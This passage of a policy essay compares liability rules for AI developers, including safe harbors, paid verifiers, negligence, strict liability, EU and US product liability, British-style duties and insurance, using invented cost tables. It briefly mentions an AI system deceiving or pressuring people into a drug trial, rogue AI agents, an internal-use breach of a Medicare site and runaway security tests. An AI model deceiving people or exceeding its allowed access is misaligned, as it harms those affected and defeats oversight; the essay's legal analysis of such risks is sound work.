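Connecticut's pilot may produce the first real evidence. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) allows up to five verifiers, requires them to propose measurable outcomes and ends the program in March 2031. According to Fathom, a University of Connecticut institute will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. The Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* page lists three hearings on HB 628 and no vote. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects the presumption to affect very few lawsuits at first.

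Illinois instead requires audits of developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and gives the auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the Illinois law as enacted. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the federal bill would also require audits. Compulsory audits let outsiders inspect a company without taking any claim away from victims, which weakens the argument that inspection requires protecting companies from lawsuits.

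### Verifiers paid by the firms they check

Under all the voluntary schemes, a developer could choose and pay its own verifier. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a race to the bottom, in which verifiers lower their standards to win business. Credit-rating agencies set a precedent: bond issuers paid them, and before 2008 they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that then collapsed. Nobody has been able to test this worry for AI, because the AI auditing industry barely exists. Trade groups opposing AB 1405 called it "virtually non-existent".

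Ball's reply is collective punishment. If the commission revokes a lax body's license, every developer that body certified loses protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Careful developers therefore have a reason to avoid a body known for leniency. The threat is strong in theory, but a commission might hesitate to use it if one body had certified most of the industry. Protection under the original SB 813 and the Ohio bill also depends on whether the system was certified when the injury happened, so a later revocation helps future victims but not the people whose injuries exposed the problem.

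The Ohio bill is harsher toward verifiers. The attorney general would have to revoke a verifier's license if a system it verified caused a material harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent, though the verifier might get a chance to fix the cause. This would give verifiers a strong reason to be strict, but also a reason to turn away risky clients, even careful ones, because one accident could close a verifier's business.

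California's law lets verifiers charge market rates but bars fees that depend on the result. This stops the crudest abuse, though a developer unhappy with an honest report can still hire someone else next year. Having the state assign verifiers would remove that option. Anthropic proposed a milder remedy in June 2026, in which government or a shared fund would pay evaluators so that none relied on a single developer.

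Verifiers would also be more careful if victims could sue them for negligent approvals. A federal draft from June 2026 instead shielded them from liability, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. If victims can't sue verifiers, the developer's choice of verifier needs much closer public oversight.

### Catching paper programs

Even an imperfect inspection can change what a firm does. Return to the $100 million product, with full protection for any firm whose care a court accepts, and suppose that courts seeing only documents accept the paper program 75% of the time. Now an outside expert reruns the firm's tests and reads its logs, and a court rejects any program the expert exposes. Costs are in millions of dollars:

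| Inspection | Courts accept paper | Cost of paper program | Cost of real care | Firm chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 2.75 | 4.10 | Paper |
| Exposes 1 paper program in 10 | 67.5% | 3.43 | 4.10 | Paper |
| Exposes 1 in 4 | 56% | 4.44 | 4.10 | Real care |
| Exposes 1 in 2 | 37.5% | 6.13 | 4.10 | Real care |
| Exposes 1 in 4, but courts accept real care only 70% of the time | 56% | 4.44 | 4.60 | Paper |

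The firm switches to real care once the inspection exposes more than one paper program in five, because that brings the acceptance rate below 60%:

75% × (1 − 20%) = 60%

Expected harm then falls from $9 million to $2 million, although the inspector may still miss most paper programs. The inspector also has to recognize real care. If clumsy inspections lead courts to reject real care 30% of the time, as in the last row, the firm returns to a paper program unless the inspection exposes at least 27% of such programs.

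Inspection does nothing about a developer too poor to pay a judgment, and a richer developer may avoid inspection if it is voluntary. If ordinary juries would accept its paperwork 75% of the time, the richer developer can stay out of the scheme, spend $0.5 million on documents and expect to pay $2.75 million in all. Illinois's compulsory audits would remove that option, provided the victim's lawyer could get the auditor's findings.

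## Would other liability rules do better?

Strict liability would make a compliance program that exists only on paper useless as a defense, because a court would not ask how careful the developer had been. But strict liability can punish firms for uncovering harm that nobody would otherwise have traced to them, and it cannot deter losses larger than a firm can pay. Ordinary negligence law without a safe harbor lets the injured person's claim proceed, though a jury can still mistake paperwork for care. Product liability falls between strict liability and negligence. British harassment law adds a duty that a regulator can enforce before anyone complains.

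American officials were arguing over these choices in the fall of 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acts on its own. Few precedents settle how careful an AI company must be, or whether the developer or the user should pay (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

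### Negligence with no safe harbor

Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defense of negligence as the main rule for advanced AI. Developers of general-purpose models aren't paid for many of the benefits those models provide. A developer that had to pay for every harm, including harm from misuse, might hold back models that were worth releasing. Under negligence, a jury can count the benefits users would lose because of a precaution as part of its cost.

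Ramakrishnan would still change the law in two ways. The first would make a careless developer liable for purely financial or emotional harm if its model behaved much like a person committing a serious wrong. That could help the customer whom the retailer's sales agent defrauded. The second is the proposal to let a case go to the jury based on a plain malfunction, which would also cover conduct resembling a crime.

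Courts have long allowed a similar inference. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street, and an English court treated the accident itself as evidence of negligence, since barrels seldom fall on people when the staff are careful. The inference is weaker for AI models, which sometimes misbehave even when their developers are careful.

An accident is stronger evidence of carelessness when carelessness is more common. In the invented example of the $100 million product, the chance of harm was 9% with a paper program and 2% with real care. If half of all developers ran paper programs, they would cause about 82% of accidents. If only one in ten did, they would cause a third, and a jury that inferred carelessness from the accident alone would usually be wrong.

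Ramakrishnan's rule allows for this because it only gets the victim to the jury. The developer can answer with its logs and test results, which the victim cannot see until the developer hands them over. Tristana Hunt's case against Wal-Mart, which she lost before trial, shows that reaching a jury matters a good deal.

In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) prefers negligence because it focuses on the people who design, test and maintain AI systems. Choi argues that rules focused on the technology let engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause. Under a reasonable-care standard, a modeler could not plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, but would not have to adopt cutting-edge research that few people use.

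Choi doubts that AI developers agree enough about good practice for this standard to work well, since decades of attempts to define reasonable software development have failed. A professional standard like the one for doctors may therefore fit better, even if a few large developers would largely set it. Choi adds that experts would have to testify about what the custom is, and that some practices are unacceptable regardless of custom. A list of the worst practices would help, as it has in cybersecurity. Running hacking tests without checking for an internet connection could go on such a list, and a good policy document would not excuse it.

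A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would create a fault-based rule that makes developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. It also covers operators and includes criminal liability, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

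Without a safe harbor, developers still benefit from paperwork, because the arithmetic of the invented example is the same when juries decide ordinary negligence cases. But the victim's lawyer can demand internal records and question engineers under oath, and the developer cannot end the case early by producing a certificate or a published protocol.

### Strict liability and near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has made one of the fullest cases for strict liability. Courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which remain risky even when done carefully, and Weil would extend it to developing advanced AI. In a negligence case, the victim must identify a precaution the developer should have taken. If nobody knows how to make a model reliably do what its developer wants, there may be no such precaution, and juries seldom ask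 whether the firm should have released the product at all.

Strict liability alone gives firms too little incentive to avoid a disaster that none of them could pay for. Weil proposes punitive damages for smaller failures that could easily have been catastrophic. In one of his examples, an AI system cannot recruit enough volunteers for a drug trial, so it deceives or pressures people into joining. Their injuries might be modest, but the same behavior in another setting could do enormous damage.

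The award would charge the developer for the catastrophe it risked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage and a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller failure of the same kind, which would cost its victims $20 million:

Expected catastrophic loss: 1/10,000 × $1 trillion = $100 million

Punitive award needed: $100 million ÷ 1/100 = $10 billion

A developer with a 1 in 100 chance of paying $10 billion has the same incentive it would have if it could pay for the catastrophe. But nobody knows whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. If it were 1 in a million, the right award would be $100 million, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between the two awards.

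The award in this example is also 500 times the victims' losses. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it had upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. That reasoning supports Weil's argument, but relying on it to defend a $10 billion award would be risky.

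The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the AI Safety Index, has drafted a simpler bill for state legislatures. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) mainly argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see", because only a few companies have the design and testing records.

Under the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, the largest developers would be strictly liable if a model caused 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Most of these totals could build up over a year, so a chatbot linked to 100 separate suicides might meet the threshold. Illinois's SB 3444 would instead give developers immunity for harms of roughly this size.

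The bill's weak point is the limited-assets problem, because the bill deals with the largest harms and doesn't require insurance. But the large AI companies could pay for many harms just above the threshold, so the threat of liability is real for those harms.

A developer that published a model's weights would also be strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe involving the model or anything others built from it, even though it could not monitor or recall the copies. Ramakrishnan's point about unpaid benefits is strongest for open models, since a developer that gives a model away earns little from most of the good the model does. Strict liability would therefore lead some developers to stop publishing weights.

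Smaller companies would mostly avoid direct liability. The bill covers only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, and exempts deployers, universities and startups that adapt someone else's model. Smaller companies could still lose access to the open models they build on. As computing gets cheaper, more firms would cross the threshold unless legislators raised it.

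Choi objects that strict liability works best when the developer knows more than a court about how to prevent harm. If developers do not know how to prevent harm at reasonable cost, strict liability only penalizes them. They could still delay the release or offer the model to fewer people, and Choi accepts that strict liability suits critics who think AI is not ready for the public.

Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, a discussion draft (Targeted News Service, October 7, 2026), is another stricter proposal. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, so the act would rule out the defense that a safe harbor offers.

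A Rhode Island bill from 2025 borrowed from employment law. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) explains that under the bill, a developer would have to pay injured non-users whenever its system did something that would count as negligence or intentional wrongdoing if a human did it. The court would presume that the system had whatever state of mind the claim required. This would close the gap left by laws that depend on intent, but developers would have to pay even if they had been careful.

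### Product liability

A 2024 EU directive on product liability treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply the new rules to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but not carelessness. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claim looks plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, or the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, the court presumes a defect.

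Manufacturers keep several defenses. Following mandatory rules is a defense only when the rules themselves caused the defect. A manufacturer can also argue that the defect arose after the product went on sale, unless a software update under its control caused the defect. The most important defense for AI applies when scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defense.

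That last defense resembles a safe harbor, but a firm's paperwork does little to establish it, because it depends on whether anyone could have discovered the fault. It could still protect AI developers more than other manufacturers, because there is no settled test for misalignment and a developer could often argue that nobody could have found the fault.

The directive covers injury, property damage and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination by itself, so it does not help a rejected job applicant. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for fault-based claims, including claims of hiring discrimination. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a firm's fault caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because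 it foresaw no agreement, so applicants have to rely on national law and existing discrimination rules.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley want something similar in the United States. Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) compares AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child. Under their bill, the AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025), a victim could win by proving carelessness, a broken promise about the product or a defect. In a defect case, the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care".

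The bill is less strict than that phrase suggests. For a design defect, the victim must usually show that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative design. Choi observes that most American product liability now depends on reasonableness in this way, despite its reputation for strictness. Jurors may compare the developer's testing with what other firms do, much as they would in a negligence case.

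The AI LEAD Act, however, would reverse the logic of a safe harbor. A product that violated a safety regulation would automatically count as defective, while compliance would only be something for the court to consider. The deployer could have to pay if the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A hospital would then have a reason to check whether the company selling it a diagnostic system could pay for a serious failure, though that burden might be too heavy for a small clinic.

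The Future of Life Institute's other model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, deals more directly with paperwork. Courts would consider a developer's testing and safety protocols, but an emergency stop that nobody could realistically use in time would not by itself defeat a claim. Developers would have to keep logs, test results and incident reports for six years. If a developer could not produce these records, the court could assume they were unfavorable.

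Product liability has a gap for models that a developer has not sold or released. Ramakrishnan argues that product liability is poorly suited to open release, stolen model weights and a developer's own internal use. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare site and Anthropic's runaway security tests both involved internal use, so the affected organizations might have to sue for negligence instead.

### A duty that does not wait for a victim

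Since October 2024, British employers have had a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent sexual harassment of their staff. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public regulator, can investigate an employer and order changes even if nobody has sued. A worker cannot sue over the duty alone, but if she wins a harassment claim and the employer breached the duty, a tribunal can raise her compensation by up to 25%.

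British law already had a stricter defense than American law. An employer avoids liability for an employee's harassment only if it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent it, whether or not the victim complained. In *Allay v. Gehlen* (2021), a case about racist remarks, the employer pointed to its equality training. The appeal tribunal upheld a ruling against the employer because the training had gone stale, as shown by staff making such remarks and managers who knew of them doing nothing. The American court that credited Wal-Mart's training in *Hunt* might have ruled for the employer.

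Parliament has since tightened the duty through the Employment Rights Act 2025, which raises it from "reasonable steps" to "all reasonable steps". The Act also makes employers responsible for harassment by customers and other outsiders, unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The government scheduled both changes for October 2026. It is too early to tell whether the duty has reduced harassment, and any study would have the same problem with complaint counts as the American research.

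Enforcement is the weak point, because the regulator has to cover all of equality and human rights law with a small budget. In February 2023, before the new duty began, it signed a legally binding agreement with McDonald's on preventing harassment. That July, the BBC reported that more than 100 current and recent workers had described harassment, abuse and bullying at the company's British restaurants. Some of this probably happened before the agreement, but the reports show why a regulator needs to keep checking after a firm signs one.

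Colorado's 2024 act came closest to giving AI firms a duty like Britain's, since the attorney general could enforce reasonable care without waiting for an injured person to sue. Such a duty is more appealing for AI than for harassment because many people harmed by AI will never find out, and a regulator can order a fix before the first disaster. A weak regulator would do little good, as New York City's enforcement of its hiring law showed. Britain partly guards against weak enforcement by also allowing penalties in cases that victims bring themselves.

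### Mandatory insurance

Compulsory insurance could accompany any of these rules, and Weil supports requiring it in proportion to a model's dangerous abilities. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is a precedent from the American nuclear industry. It requires each plant operator to buy private insurance, about $500 million per site in recent years, and if an accident's damages exceed that amount, all operators contribute to a shared pool. Total cover is about $16 billion, and the operators' liability is capped at that amount unless Congress requires more.

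The shared pool gives each operator a reason to worry about the others' safety. A similar pool might lead AI developers to monitor one another, but its cap would again leave victims with the largest losses. Insurers have decades of experience with nuclear power but very little with AI agents. Choi expects that malpractice policies for AI professionals would need experimental pricing. The *AI Liability Report* (2025) from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls for more research on combining approaches to liability.

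### The case for protection

The argument for a safe harbor starts with the uncertainty that all these rules leave. The AI Frontiers essay warns that judges without technical expertise could accidentally shape the technology, and counts more than 1,000 AI bills under consideration in mid-2025. Large companies can hire lawyers to track them, but a small developer with a useful product may stay out of the market. This is a good argument for one clear national standard, which need not include immunity. The essay also warns of "accountability theatre", in which firms produce paperwork instead of safety, and a badly designed safe harbor would encourage that.

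Pearson (2026) proposes a narrower rule, a negligence shield for the end users of AI models. An ordinary user cannot inspect a model or predict its failures, so the case for protecting users is stronger than the case for protecting developers. The shield is also compatible with strict liability for developers, and the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill exempts end users too.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence but raises a more serious concern, arguing that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks that the public depends on them to find.

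Suppose a developer suspects a fault that will do $10 million of expected harm if nobody touches it. For $2.5 million, the developer could investigate and repair part of the fault, cutting the expected harm to $4 million. Juries would find it negligent 30% of the time if it never looked, and 90% of the time if its own records showed that it knew about the part it left. Under strict liability it pays for all the harm that victims trace to it. These are the developer's expected costs, again with invented numbers and in millions of dollars:

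| Rule | Does not look | Looks and repairs part | Developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 3.0 | 6.1 | Not to look |
| Negligence, with a safe harbor for firms that look and repair | 3.0 | 2.5 | To look |
| Negligence, where juries find fault 65% of the time if records are missing | 6.5 | 6.1 | To look |
| Strict liability | 10.0 | 6.5 | To look |
| Strict liability, where victims trace only a third of the harm unless the firm looks | 3.3 | 6.5 | Not to look |

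Society is better off in every row if the firm looks, because repairs and remaining harm then cost $6.5 million instead of $10 million. The safe harbor gets the firm to look, but victims bear the remaining $4 million of harm. A rule that penalizes missing records also gets the firm to look and leaves most victims with a claim, provided juries can tell which records a careful firm would have. Strict liability works too when victims can find out who harmed them. It fails in the last row for the reason Arlen and Kraakman gave in their theory of self-monitoring.

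Ramakrishnan does not think changes to tort law can solve this problem and wants regulators or neutral experts to have the power to make sure developers investigate. Another remedy is to limit the use of a developer's investigation as evidence, without shielding the developer from liability. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars a victim from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, so that defendants are not afraid to make repairs. A 2005 federal law similarly keeps certain hospital safety reports out of malpractice suits. An AI version would let an injured person sue and use the developer's ordinary logs, but not its analysis of what went wrong. Hospitals and patients have fought over which records the 2005 law covers, and a developer would have a strong incentive to label its most damaging test results as part of an investigation.
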